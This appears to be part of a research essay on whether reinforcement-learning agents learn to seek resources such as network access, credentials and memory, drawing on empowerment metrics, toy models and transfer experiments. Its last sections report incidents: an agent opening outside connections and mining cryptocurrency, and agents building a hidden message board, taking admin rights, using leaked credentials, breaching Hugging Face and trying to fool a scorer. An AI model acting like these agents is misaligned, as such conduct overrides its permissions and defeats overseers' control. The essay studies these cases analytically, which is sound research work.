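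Here s is the current state, a is the agent's action, and s* is a state the agent reaches later. The top of the fraction is the probability of s* given the action, and the bottom is its probability when the action is unknown. The average is over the states and actions that occur when the agent follows its policy. The number of steps from s to s* is random, with smaller numbers more likely, and a discount rate controls how quickly the probability falls as that number grows.

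Suppose an agent at a login page is equally likely to type the right password or a wrong one. An observer who doesn't know which it typed can predict whether it will be logged in with probability 0.5, and one who knows can predict it with probability 1. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the page ignored both passwords, knowing which one the agent typed wouldn't improve the prediction, and empowerment would be zero.

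Nobody can list all the states of a website, so Song and colleagues estimate these probabilities from text. Their method, EELMA, turns each page and action into a list of numbers. It then trains networks to tell the page that really came later from pages taken at random from other attempts. One score uses only the current page, and the other also uses the action:

estimate = the average of [ score with the action − score without it ]

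The estimate is high when knowing the action makes the later page much easier to recognize. Song and colleagues checked it on two small games where they could also calculate empowerment directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean that both gave the same ordering of states.

### Empowerment on websites

Song and colleagues also applied the method to WebArena, a set of working imitation websites, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On the imitations of GitLab and Reddit and in a shop's administration panel, models with more empowerment tended to earn higher rewards, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The rewards gave more credit for finishing quickly. Each site had only four models, so adding a few more could easily change these correlations. Across all sites and models, the correlation was weaker, at 0.39,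 but simpler measures, such as how many different states a model visited, did worse.

On the public side of the shop, empowerment and reward were unrelated. GPT-4o had 0.69 bits of empowerment and GPT-4o-mini had 0.50, but GPT-4o-mini earned slightly more reward. These tasks often involved comparing prices, so Song and colleagues suggest that the models were limited by their reasoning rather than by their influence over the site.

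Qwen's Reddit result is more relevant to network access. Qwen did badly on the tasks, but its estimated empowerment, meaning its influence over what it saw next, was close to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of 106 attempts, it left the imitation Reddit for outside sites, mostly the real Reddit. The variety of pages it reached through the open internet inflated the estimate but didn't help it finish the tasks or earn more reward.

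Invalid actions can also inflate the estimate. In a customer-service test where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the tasks, the smaller models used commands that didn't exist and got many different error messages. Since each command predicted its error message, these models had the highest empowerment scores.

In the login study, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration panel, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before starting its task. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember one previous step, and on none of 20 attempts when it couldn't. GPT-4o-mini could also remember one previous step but failed all 182 attempts.

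Averaged by attempt, typing valid login details had an estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, and typing invalid ones had −0.094. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second number reflects error in the estimate, and only the difference between the two is informative. Most of the reliable evidence comes from passwords, where valid entries scored 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112. The gap for usernames was similar but could be due to chance, partly because there were so few invalid ones. A correct username also gives no access until the right password is entered.

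Within this environment, being logged in passes all three tests, because the agent could bring it about, it lasted, and every task needed it. WebArena gave no reward for the login itself. But the agent's instructions included the address of the page with the passwords, so it didn't have to discover that credentials existed or decide on its own that they might be useful. The study shows that one can detect an important gain of access from a record of an agent's actions, but it gives little reason to think the agent would look for passwords it didn't need.

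### How empowerment differs from POWER

POWER and empowerment both tend to rise when an agent has more options. POWER measures how well the agent could do across many reward functions, while empowerment doesn't use rewards. In a predictable environment, the original form of empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Going from 100 reachable outcomes to 200 therefore adds 1 bit of empowerment, but only 0.005 to POWER in the earlier calculation. A website with thousands of irrelevant pages can give an agent a lot of empowerment and very little extra value.

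Turner and colleagues criticize the original form of empowerment for requiring an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, the answer depends on whether that number is odd or even. In another, two positions have equal empowerment, although only one lets the agent choose an early reward and a later one independently. Song and colleagues average over many step counts instead of fixing one.

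But their version depends on what the agent actually does, while POWER assumes the best possible policy for each reward function. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, an observer learns nothing new from seeing the action, and the formula gives zero no matter how many options the agent had. An agent that always logged in would score zero at that step, even if the login were essential.

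Under certain assumptions, a theorem shows that an agent's average reward over many goals is at least a constant times the square root of its empowerment. These assumptions include uniformly random rewards, which real training tasks are unlikely to have, and an agent that can reach every state from its starting point, which separate containers prevent. Varying a resource and comparing scores is a more reliable way to find out whether it helps with a set of tasks.

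### Whether agents seek what helps them

A resource can be valuable even if no agent has learned to seek it. In the memory experiment, for example, extra memory raised the score of an agent that had done nothing to get it.

Lookups of published fixes are better evidence about seeking, because the agents could choose whether to look, and their choices differed widely. Opus 4.8 lost 14 points when Cursor blocked access to the answers, while Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing, although both had had the same access to the same tasks. Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, with an open network, contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 attempts. The value of the fixes can't explain these differences by itself. An explanation also needs facts about the models, such as how well they can solve the bugs alone and what they have learned to regard as cheating.

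Instructions matter too. Jain saw more lookups after telling a model to keep working without stopping. Adams and colleagues told their model not to copy solutions, which reduced copying but didn't end it. Before they attempted any training task with a reward, agents may also have picked up the habit of looking things up from human programmers, who search the web and read old code changes all the time.

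None of these comparisons varied what the agents were trained on while holding everything else fixed. Poolside's model comes closest, since its score jumped mid-training. But that was a single run, and we can't tell from a sudden jump whether the model had learned to search histories for fixes or to look for useful material anywhere.

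## Training experiments on what carries over between computer environments

When an agent picks up a habit in training, such as reading published fixes, researchers have to test the agent in an environment it didn't train in to find out how general the habit is. If training in one environment changes an agent's behavior or skill in another, the change has transferred.

Habits can spread between tasks without an exact common state space, because an agent uses one set of weights for every task. A training update after a bug repair can change what the agent does on a booking site, even if no state abstraction fits both. Conversely, an agent that learned to open a connection in one container may not try it in another with identical rules, perhaps because the instructions look different. Comparing state spaces therefore can't settle whether a habit of gaining resources will spread.

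### A toy model of how a habit spreads

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, describes a simple mathematical model of this process. The model divides an agent's attempts into those where the agent reasons about how to earn reward, for instance by asking what the grader will score highly, and those where it just does the task. The post focuses on the first habit, called reward-seeking, but a footnote extends the discussion to any habit that helps on a large enough part of training, including power-seeking. We can therefore apply the model to a habit of connecting to the network before starting work.

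Whether the habit takes over depends on how common it is at the start, how much it raises the chance of success, how quickly the agent improves at each way of working, and how far each lesson transfers to other environments.

Let p be the share of attempts in which the agent connects first, c its success rate when it connects, and o its success rate when it works offline. One simple way to write the assumptions down for a single environment, with all learning speeds set to 1, is

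change in the log-odds of p = p(1 − p)(c − o)

change in the log-odds of c = p × c(1 − c)

change in the log-odds of o = (1 − p) × o(1 − o)

The log-odds of p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and using it keeps p between 0 and 1. In the first line, the habit grows as long as connecting gives better results. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the agent practices it.

Suppose the agent connects in 5% of attempts at first, and succeeds in 60% of those but only 40% of the rest. Because it works offline 19 times as often, its offline skill improves 19 times as fast. Its success rate offline then overtakes its success rate when connected before it starts connecting noticeably more often.

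If a tenth of what each environment teaches about the habit and about working online transfers to every other environment, training in 1,000 environments instead of one makes those two changes about 100 times as large. The change in offline skills stays the same if those skills don't transfer at all.

| Number of environments | Share of attempts that connect first, once the agent succeeds on about 80% |
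|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | About 75%, and still rising |

*Physics of RL* similarly finds that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more environments it needs. When its initial frequency and the number of environments are plotted on logarithmic axes, the boundary between emerging and not emerging is roughly a straight line. The conclusion also held in simulations where environments differed and lessons transferred further between similar ones. It holds only if the habit helps on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills.

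In this model, a habit could also spread to tasks where it does harm. In the earlier example, one task in ten needed the network, and connecting lowered the score by 0.02 on the others. If one of those other tasks is trained alongside 100 more environments, ten of which need the network, its own lesson is −0.02. The lessons from the rest add up to 10 × 0.98 − 90 × 0.02 = 8, and a tenth of that is 0.8, which is 40 times as strong as the task's own lesson and in the opposite direction. The pressure weakens once the agent reliably connects where it needs to, and the small loss in score can then slowly undo the habit elsewhere. A training run that stops early could leave the habit in place.

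These results follow from assumptions, several of which *Physics of RL* calls strong and unrealistic. One is that getting better at the task offline doesn't help the agent online, when in reality an agent that writes better code will benefit in both cases. According to the post, allowing for this would make the general habit easier to learn. The model also ignores penalties for long attempts, such as the one in Beam's training, which would discourage unnecessary steps. One commenter wanted the model to include a cost for learning each skill, and pointed out that generality isn't unique to reward-seeking, since arithmetic also works across many environments.

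Adding environments doesn't necessarily add the relevant kind of diversity. An agent trained in a thousand containers where the network never helps would learn nothing about connecting to it. If each container offers a different kind of access through a different command, what the agent learns in one may hardly transfer to the others.

### Traits that rise together with the reward

A habit doesn't have to cause success to become more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for how any trait changes during reinforcement learning, and found that it was the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For behavior that one can see in the transcript, it is

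change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

Here s measures the trait in one attempt, for instance 1 if the agent connects and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the factor by which a training update changes that attempt's probability. The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to become more likely. (For traits measured inside the network, a second term covers changes in how the model represents them.)

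Suppose an agent connects to the network in 20% of its attempts, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. If an update makes every successful attempt 10% more likely, and failures correspondingly less likely, the share of attempts that connect rises from 20% to about 20.6%. It rises by the same amount even if connecting didn't help and the agent just tended to connect in attempts where it also read the instructions more carefully.

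Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from a user, and earned a reward only for correct answers. The share of correct hints ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. Afterwards they gave each trained model 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

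Copying the hints makes sense for a weak model. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time doubles the score. The model later kept copying hints even when doing so could only lower its score. But the test used the same kind of question as the training, so it doesn't show that the habit carries over to a new environment.

The estimates from the equation closely matched the measured changes. The equation is true by definition when one knows all the probabilities, so the match mainly confirms that the estimates are accurate. To predict whether a trait will rise, one still has to know how it correlates with success.

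Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same problem with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can target the cause of an unwanted trait. Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

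That agrees with *Physics of RL*, but the two aren't independent because van der Weij commented on drafts of the post. Even if a framework tracks changes in traits correctly, people may not have applied it to network access or passwords.

### Training has to see the behavior succeed

A trait that never appears has no covariance with anything. In tests by Soubki and colleagues on a simulated agent, a trait that none of the possible actions displayed could neither rise nor fall, however strongly it would have correlated with reward. The same limit kept the Atari agent in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

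Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often a useful action has to succeed before a model learns it in training, in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text puzzles. In one, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and a key and a hammer lie next to it. The key usually works but sometimes fails by chance. Occasionally the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After two failures with the key, it is usually better to switch to the hammer.

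The researchers controlled how often the puzzles in the first stage of training showed such a switch. They then trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares a group of attempts at each problem. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, but if at least one attempt switches to the hammer and wins, the model learns to switch a little more often.

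The expected number of groups with such a win predicted the outcome well. With about 10, one run in ten learned to switch. With about 35 the odds were even, and with about 80 nine runs in ten learned it. For a group of N attempts that each have a probability q of switching and winning, the chance of at least one win is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If an agent opens a network connection and succeeds because of it in one attempt per thousand, a group of 16 attempts has about a 1.6% chance of including a win. Reaching 35 wins would take about 2,200 groups on average. The 35-win threshold comes from the puzzle world and changed with the learning rate and other settings, so the 2,200 figure is only an illustration. But Beam's training included over 100 million attempts, enough for an action that leads to success once in a million attempts to do so about 100 times.

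Below the threshold, training made the rare action even rarer because it kept rewarding the key. When the switch made up at most one in 232 relevant decisions in the first stage of training, none of 90 runs learned it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then increased the number of attempts fourfold and eightfold for the one-in-232 case, and 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

Agents that learned to switch tools at any of the nine obstacles tested usually learned to do so at all of them. Of 210 runs, 53 produced switching at all nine obstacles, 19 at some and 138 at none. In one run, the agent never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general rule of trying the other tool after the usual one fails.

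This is a clear case of a habit spreading to situations where training never directly rewarded it. But the puzzles made this easy, because every obstacle had the same structure and the models had seen thousands of examples of each before reinforcement learning began. A blocked download and a login page have much less in common than two of the puzzles' locked obstacles. The largest model also had only 85 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a modern agent.

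The strategies a model tries before reinforcement learning begins therefore matter a great deal. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes this point with another simple model, in which strategies that are common early on become more common and others become rarer. Early attempts are likely to include common ways of gaining access, such as asking for administrator rights, but might never include an obscure one.

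### Skills that transfer between shell tasks

There is more evidence about skills than about habits. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained agents on 8,770 terminal tasks, nearly 2,000 of them from Endless Terminals, and compared two methods. The first was GRPO, which adjusts the model only on the text it writes itself. The second, ECHO, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print in reply:

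total loss = GRPO loss + 0.05 × prediction loss

The terminal's replies are already in the transcript, so ECHO can train on them without extra attempts, even when the replies come from failed attempts.

The agents then attempted four sets of tasks they had not trained on. The first set came from the same collection as the training tasks, and the other three came from elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

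| Model and training | Same collection (100 tasks) | Development set (71) | OpenThoughts-TBLite (100) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 34.2 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 1.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 54.9 | 16.2 | 9.5 | 2.70 |
| Qwen3-8B, ECHO | 63.7 | 18.9 | 11.4 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 35.3 | 12.1 | 5.7 | 4.27 |
| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | 60.3 | 17.9 | 9.8 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-14B, ECHO | 65.0 | 19.8 | 15.1 | 10.79 |

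Both methods produced skills that worked in new containers. The percentage-point gains shrank as the tests became less familiar. With GRPO, Qwen3-8B gained 21 points on the same collection and about one on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The relative gains were larger on the three less familiar tests, where the model had started with few successes. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it went from 7 successes in 445 attempts to 12 with GRPO and 23 with ECHO. A few lucky attempts can noticeably change counts this small.

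All four tests were terminal tasks in containers, so the results aren't evidence about browsers or desktops. They also provide little evidence about network access, because Shrivastava and colleagues removed tasks about infrastructure and networking from the existing collections before training.

Shen and colleagues found a similar improvement with far fewer environments. They trained Qwen3-8B on 560 tasks from SETA, leaving out those that were too hard for it to learn from. The reward was the share of tests passed, plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing them all. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the trained model solved an average of 10.7% of the tasks over eight runs, a fairer figure than the 12% from its best run. The untrained model averaged 3.1%. The same kind of training raised the score of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 40% to 43%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the gain could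 be partly noise.

SETA's training also helped with other programming work. The table counts a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CompileBench, building real software (15 tasks) | 1 | 6 |
| CRUST-Bench, translating C programs into Rust (100) | 15 | 24 |
| QuixBugs, repairing short programs (80) | 6 | 12 |

An agent that had learned to read error messages and try again would do better on all three tasks, even if their containers had little else in common. In the Nginx task, the trained agent recovered from the missing `sudo` program, while the untrained ones got stuck. This behavior is useful in general, and it includes working around obstacles. One can't tell from the scores alone whether the agent has become more inclined to gain access or just better at dealing with errors.

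### What a learned model of the terminal can show

ECHO's other result is more closely related to transition functions. Shrivastava and colleagues measured how well each trained agent predicted the terminal's output in 2,168 attempts by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The agents had not produced these attempts, so they couldn't predict well just by learning patterns in their own behavior.

The measure was cross-entropy, which converts to the typical probability the agent gave each piece of text the terminal printed. For Qwen3-8B, ECHO raised this probability from about 75% to 93% on the same collection of tasks, from 63% to 73% on the development set, and from 70% to 78% on OpenThoughts-TBLite.

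The improvement on unfamiliar tasks is evidence that terminals share some rules a model can learn, because the model couldn't have memorized the output for containers it had never seen. It improved more on the familiar collection, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to those tasks, such as how their files and error messages tend to look.

GRPO alone raised the success rate on terminal tasks but barely changed the agent's predictions of what its commands would do. Improved scores across many containers are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned a transition function the containers share. It may have learned which commands tend to work, or to check its answer before finishing.

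Training an agent only to predict terminal output can also change how it acts. Shrivastava and colleagues removed the reward and continued training their best 8B agent on prediction alone. Its success rate rose by 10 points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 on the development set, but fell by 3.9 on OpenThoughts-TBLite. They suspect that Python errors point more directly to the next step, whereas OpenThoughts-TBLite tasks depend more on files and processes the agent can't see.

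The benefit of ECHO seems to depend on what the model already knows. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compared ECHO with GRPO after an earlier training stage had taught the model to predict terminal output. At the 8B size, the model trained with ECHO solved 22 tasks and the one trained with GRPO solved 24. This small difference gives no sign that more prediction training during reinforcement learning helped.

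A single network's success at predicting both terminal output and web pages wouldn't show that shells and websites share transitions. One network can translate French and play chess, and it could likewise hold separate rules for shells and websites and choose between them by how the transcript looks. Stronger evidence would be that a network trained only on shells then needed fewer examples to learn how a website behaves. Even then, the improvement might come from familiarity with the wording of error messages.

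Researchers could test for a particular shared feature more directly by giving the model two transcripts that are identical except that an early download failed in one of them, then having it predict the result of a new install command. A model that has learned the feature "network open" should predict an error after the failed download and success in the other case. If it did this with package managers and servers that did not appear in its training, that would be good evidence of a shared transition for network access.

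Such a model would still only know what a connection does. Whether the agent tries to get one is a separate matter.

### Transfer between websites

An experiment with browser agents tested whether similar-looking environments are enough for training to carry over. Pandya and colleagues built shallow and deep imitations of two live sites, Allrecipes and Hugging Face. The shallow ones posed short, self-contained tasks, while in the deep ones an early action changed what the agent could do later. They trained one model on successful attempts in each kind and tested it on the live sites.

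| Live site | Before training | After shallow training | After deep training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

The training used imitation learning from a stronger model, GPT-5.4, rather than reinforcement learning. The differences also involve few tasks. On Hugging Face, deep training led to success on about six more of the 37 tasks, and the five-point changes on Allrecipes amount to only about two tasks. The two sets of training attempts were similar in size but not matched one for one. Pandya and colleagues take the results as evidence that shallow training can be worse than none, not as an estimate of how much depth helps.

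According to Pandya and colleagues, the shallow training failed because the model picked up habits that an easy environment never penalizes, such as taking too many steps, going in circles and repeating actions that do nothing. After deep training, the agent used up all its steps on 9 Hugging Face tasks, down from 15. The mock and live sites had enough in common for habits to carry over, but whether those habits were useful depended on whether the sites' transitions matched.

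A second experiment tested transfer between two parts of a web page. One set of environments trained agents to use date pickers, the small calendars on booking sites, and another trained them to use nested filters, such as those for narrowing a search by price and size. The tests used designs that the agents had not trained on.

| Training | Unfamiliar date pickers | Unfamiliar filters |
|---|---|---|
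| None | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Date pickers only | – | 82.1% |
| Filters only | 50.7% | – |
| Both | 57.3% | 84.8% |

Training only on filters produced most of the improvement on date pickers, and vice versa. Choosing a date and setting a price limit have different effects on a site, so the agents probably learned something more general, such as checking whether a click worked before moving on. Training on both also raised the success rate on Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites, from 29.5% to 34.3%.

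Echoverse also offers some evidence that diversity matters. Adding environments kept improving the agents after more attempts in the same environments had stopped helping. But the agents improved at tasks the developers wanted done, and this result doesn't test whether diversity favors seeking reward or resources.

None of these experiments trained agents in a shell and tested them in a browser or on a desktop, or the reverse. Shen and colleagues name graphical interfaces as a direction for future work. Transfer within shells and within browsers makes some transfer between them plausible, since an agent in either has to read results and correct its mistakes, but we can't infer from it how much to expect.

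### Unwanted habits

Among unwanted habits, cheating is the closest to looking up published fixes, which the previous section described. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported that cheating learned in training spread to other graded tasks but little beyond them. If resource-seeking spread the same way, an agent might look for extra access whenever it expected a checker to score its work, but rarely in ordinary conversation. That would differ from a general desire for power, but it could still matter in the many jobs where programs test an agent's output.

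Reward-seeking has also appeared without anyone training for it. *Physics of RL* mentions natural examples from earlier work on scheming and raises the question of whether they came from peculiarities of that training or reflect something more general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader would reward.

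An attempt to replicate o3's rise in reward-seeking on the open model Olmo 3 failed, so it is unclear whether reward-seeking normally grows over a long training run or whether something particular to o3 caused it. Both results concern what a model does when it knows what the grader wants. An agent could learn to please graders without ever trying to obtain passwords or memory, and it could learn to collect passwords without thinking about graders.

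### An experiment on resource-seeking

Transferring a skill is different from transferring a tendency to seek resources. An agent that can install Nginx in an unfamiliar container has a useful skill, but it is seeking resources only if it also gains access its task doesn't call for. ECHO, SETA and Echoverse all measured whether agents finished more tasks, and none counted how often an agent acquired something it didn't need.

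An experiment could test this with shell tasks in containers where the network starts closed and one permitted command opens it. Researchers would train copies of the same model under three conditions, with the same number of attempts in each:

1. Half the tasks need a package that is available only online, so opening the network often pays off.
2. The tasks and the command are the same, but the package is already in the container, so opening the network never helps.
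3. The package is online and the network is open from the start, so the agent learns to use a connection but never has to get one.

Comparing the first two conditions would show the effect of rewarding access. Comparing the first and third would separate seeking a connection from being used to having one. The trained agents would then face four kinds of new tasks:

| New tasks | What more acquisition in the first condition would indicate |
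|---|---|
| Shell tasks that need the network | A skill that transfers |
| Shell tasks that don't need it | A habit of connecting |
| Shell tasks that offer unneeded memory or administrator rights | Resource-seeking that extends beyond the network |
| Browser or desktop tasks that offer an unneeded permission | Resource-seeking that extends beyond the shell |

The instructions should make clear when network access is unnecessary, because otherwise an agent that connects just in case might be acting sensibly. Researchers would also have to distinguish opening a connection from testing whether one exists, for instance by recording changes to the network setting rather than searching transcripts for the word "network". Training with several differently named commands would show whether the agent had learned more than a particular phrase.

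To test the prediction about diversity, researchers could spread the same total number of attempts over 10, 100 or 1,000 different environments. If the toy model is right, unneeded acquisition should rise with the number of environments, provided that access helps on average and that what the agent learns transfers between environments. Adding a small penalty for each unneeded step in some runs but not others would show how easily developers could prevent unneeded acquisition.

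*Physics of RL* proposes similar experiments on reward-seeking. Researchers would first teach a model the habit by imitation, so that reinforcement learning doesn't need an enormous number of attempts to discover it. They would then train on one environment at a time, measure transfer to the others, and check whether training on more environments lets a rarer habit take over. Experiments on network access may need less imitation training, because models already know how to download things.

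The experiment would need several training runs per condition, not just many attempts by one agent. In the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, runs with the same settings often ended with opposite results. If a habit develops in half of all runs, a study with one run has a 50% chance of missing it, and a study with five has about a 3% chance.

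## Reports of agents acquiring resources

Two AI developers have published accounts of agents that took resources nobody had given them. Alibaba's agent ROME opened a connection to an outside machine and used its developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. OpenAI's agents took over shared storage and used other people's credentials. Neither case was a planned experiment with a comparison group. Each case's value as evidence about training depends on whether it happened in training or in a test, whether the resource could have raised the agent's score, whether the reward favored acquiring it, and whether agents did the same on different tasks.

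### ROME's outside connection and its mining

ROME is an open-source agent trained on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks, mostly in software. Its developers describe it in *Let It Flow* (2025). Each task ran in its own container with its own network rules, and the system could run tens of thousands of containers at once.

Alibaba's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the company's training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach the internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computation to earn digital coins. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the alerts kept returning at irregular times across several runs. When the team compared the alerts with the training logs, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and that the agent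 was issuing the commands itself.

Mining cryptocurrency can't make a failing test pass. An outside connection could in principle help with a task, for instance by supplying a missing library, but the developers write that these actions were neither requested nor needed for the tasks.

They believe that the behavior emerged under reinforcement learning. To show that the reward favored it, they would have to compare the scores of attempts with and without mining, or compare ROME with the same model before reinforcement learning. Their account includes neither comparison. Mining could also have become more common just by occurring in attempts that succeeded for other reasons, as Soubki and colleagues' equation shows. The behavior recurred across runs, but the account doesn't list the tasks involved, so we can't tell how varied they were.

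The developers call these events "instrumental side effects" of tool use, an odd phrase because an instrumental step serves a further goal and a side effect doesn't. They name no goal that the coins or the connection served, and they don't write that ROME wanted money or was trying to escape. A press account that gives it such a motive goes beyond the published evidence.

### Shared storage and outside credentials at OpenAI

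The OpenAI case began in training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report. Many of the company's containers had no internet access but could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they shared one login for it.

On May 8, 2026, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online documents the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to get online, failed, and incidentally left a file in the package service. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note there asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By late May, agents had also gained internet access, partly by using information from the board.

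In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the service during an evaluation called ExploitGym. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code. In early July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. OpenAI restarted the evaluations on July 7, and a day later agents had a new message board.

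Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

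The agents acquired internet access, computing capacity in an outside customer's cloud workspace, and login credentials that their owners had accidentally made public. They used these to get more credentials and some private data from Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before Hugging Face knew whose agents were responsible, confirms access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

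The July events took place in an evaluation, which measures a model without changing its weights. But the research model behind most of them had trained while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. Rebuilding the package service erased the messages but did not undo anything the model had learned from using them. Agents may have found the idea again partly because of that training, although a capable agent with an impossible task might also have come up with it independently.

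### What the agents believed about their scores

Within hours of starting the July board, agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task without using the flaw. They did not simply submit the flags and stop, because they concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They had read the published description of ExploitGym, which includes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw.

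The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI's version had no such check. Wijk and colleagues say the computed flag would have earned full marks. OpenAI confirms that the days the agents spent trying to fool the nonexistent scorer did not raise their scores.

This makes it harder to predict behavior from a task's reward function. According to OpenAI's scoring code, an agent with the flag had no use for further access. But the agents acted on their beliefs about the score, which came partly from a document about a different version of the test. Agents can therefore seek a resource because they expect it to raise their score, even if it fails the earlier criterion of raising the attainable score.

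Wijk and colleagues found that learning how the scorer worked was a more important motive for the intrusion than getting the answers or rebelling. They had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the hour with the most newcomers, and an agent could have several motives. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said that they had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. A headline the next day, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), suggested something closer to a rebellion.

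| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

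The 66 agents with a broader interest come closest to treating access as useful for many purposes. OpenAI likewise reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access and credentials that might help the group. These classifications are rough because Wijk and colleagues had no time to check them closely. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced its actions.

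Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help other agents. That is hard to explain if each agent was only pursuing its own score. However, many of them believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, which would have left them little to lose.

### How storage joined the containers

Suppose agents in the imaginary containers from earlier can read and write the same store, and container A has a network connection but container B does not. The agent in A downloads the library and saves a copy in the store. Before, the agent in B could finish only without the library, which gave it a POWER of 1/2. Now it can finish with or without the library, so its POWER is 2/3, even though B still has no network connection.

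With a common store, changes made by the agent in A become part of the state of the agent in B, because they can affect what happens there. When the containers were separate, no action led from one to another, so listing them together added nothing to the averaging argument. Reflection AI's shared store of downloads is a mild form of the link between containers. OpenAI's package service had a similar everyday purpose, but agents found that it could also hold messages.

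The store was also unaffected when containers crashed. During the July evaluation, some containers crashed and restarted from an earlier point. This returned the agent's memory to that point, but its messages stayed on the board, so agents began saving their notes there.

On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used it to regain administrator rights. The second model had gone through different later training, so storage alone carried the resource from one model's agents to the other's.

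Storage can also change what the reward encourages. When containers run one after another, rewarding each attempt for its own score encourages agents to look for anything useful that earlier attempts left behind, but not to leave anything for later ones. OpenAI's agents ran at the same time, so an agent that posted a request could receive an answer while it was still working, and posting could raise its own score. OpenAI thinks the habit of posting began in other training, where agents had an official tool for working together. Over one later training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

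This brings OpenAI's tasks somewhat closer to the setting of the averaging argument. A spreadsheet task and a software attack now shared a feature that the same actions could change. But the theorems describe one agent in an environment whose transition function stays fixed. What an agent found on the board depended on hundreds of other agents, so the same action could have a different result an hour later.

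The agents' goals didn't vary much either. Those on the July board had different programs to attack, but nearly all believed they had to satisfy the same scorer, so a way to fool it would have helped all of them. Their common interest in access may therefore have come as much from what they thought their rewards had in common as from their shared storage.

### Text, impossible tasks, faulty environments and reward

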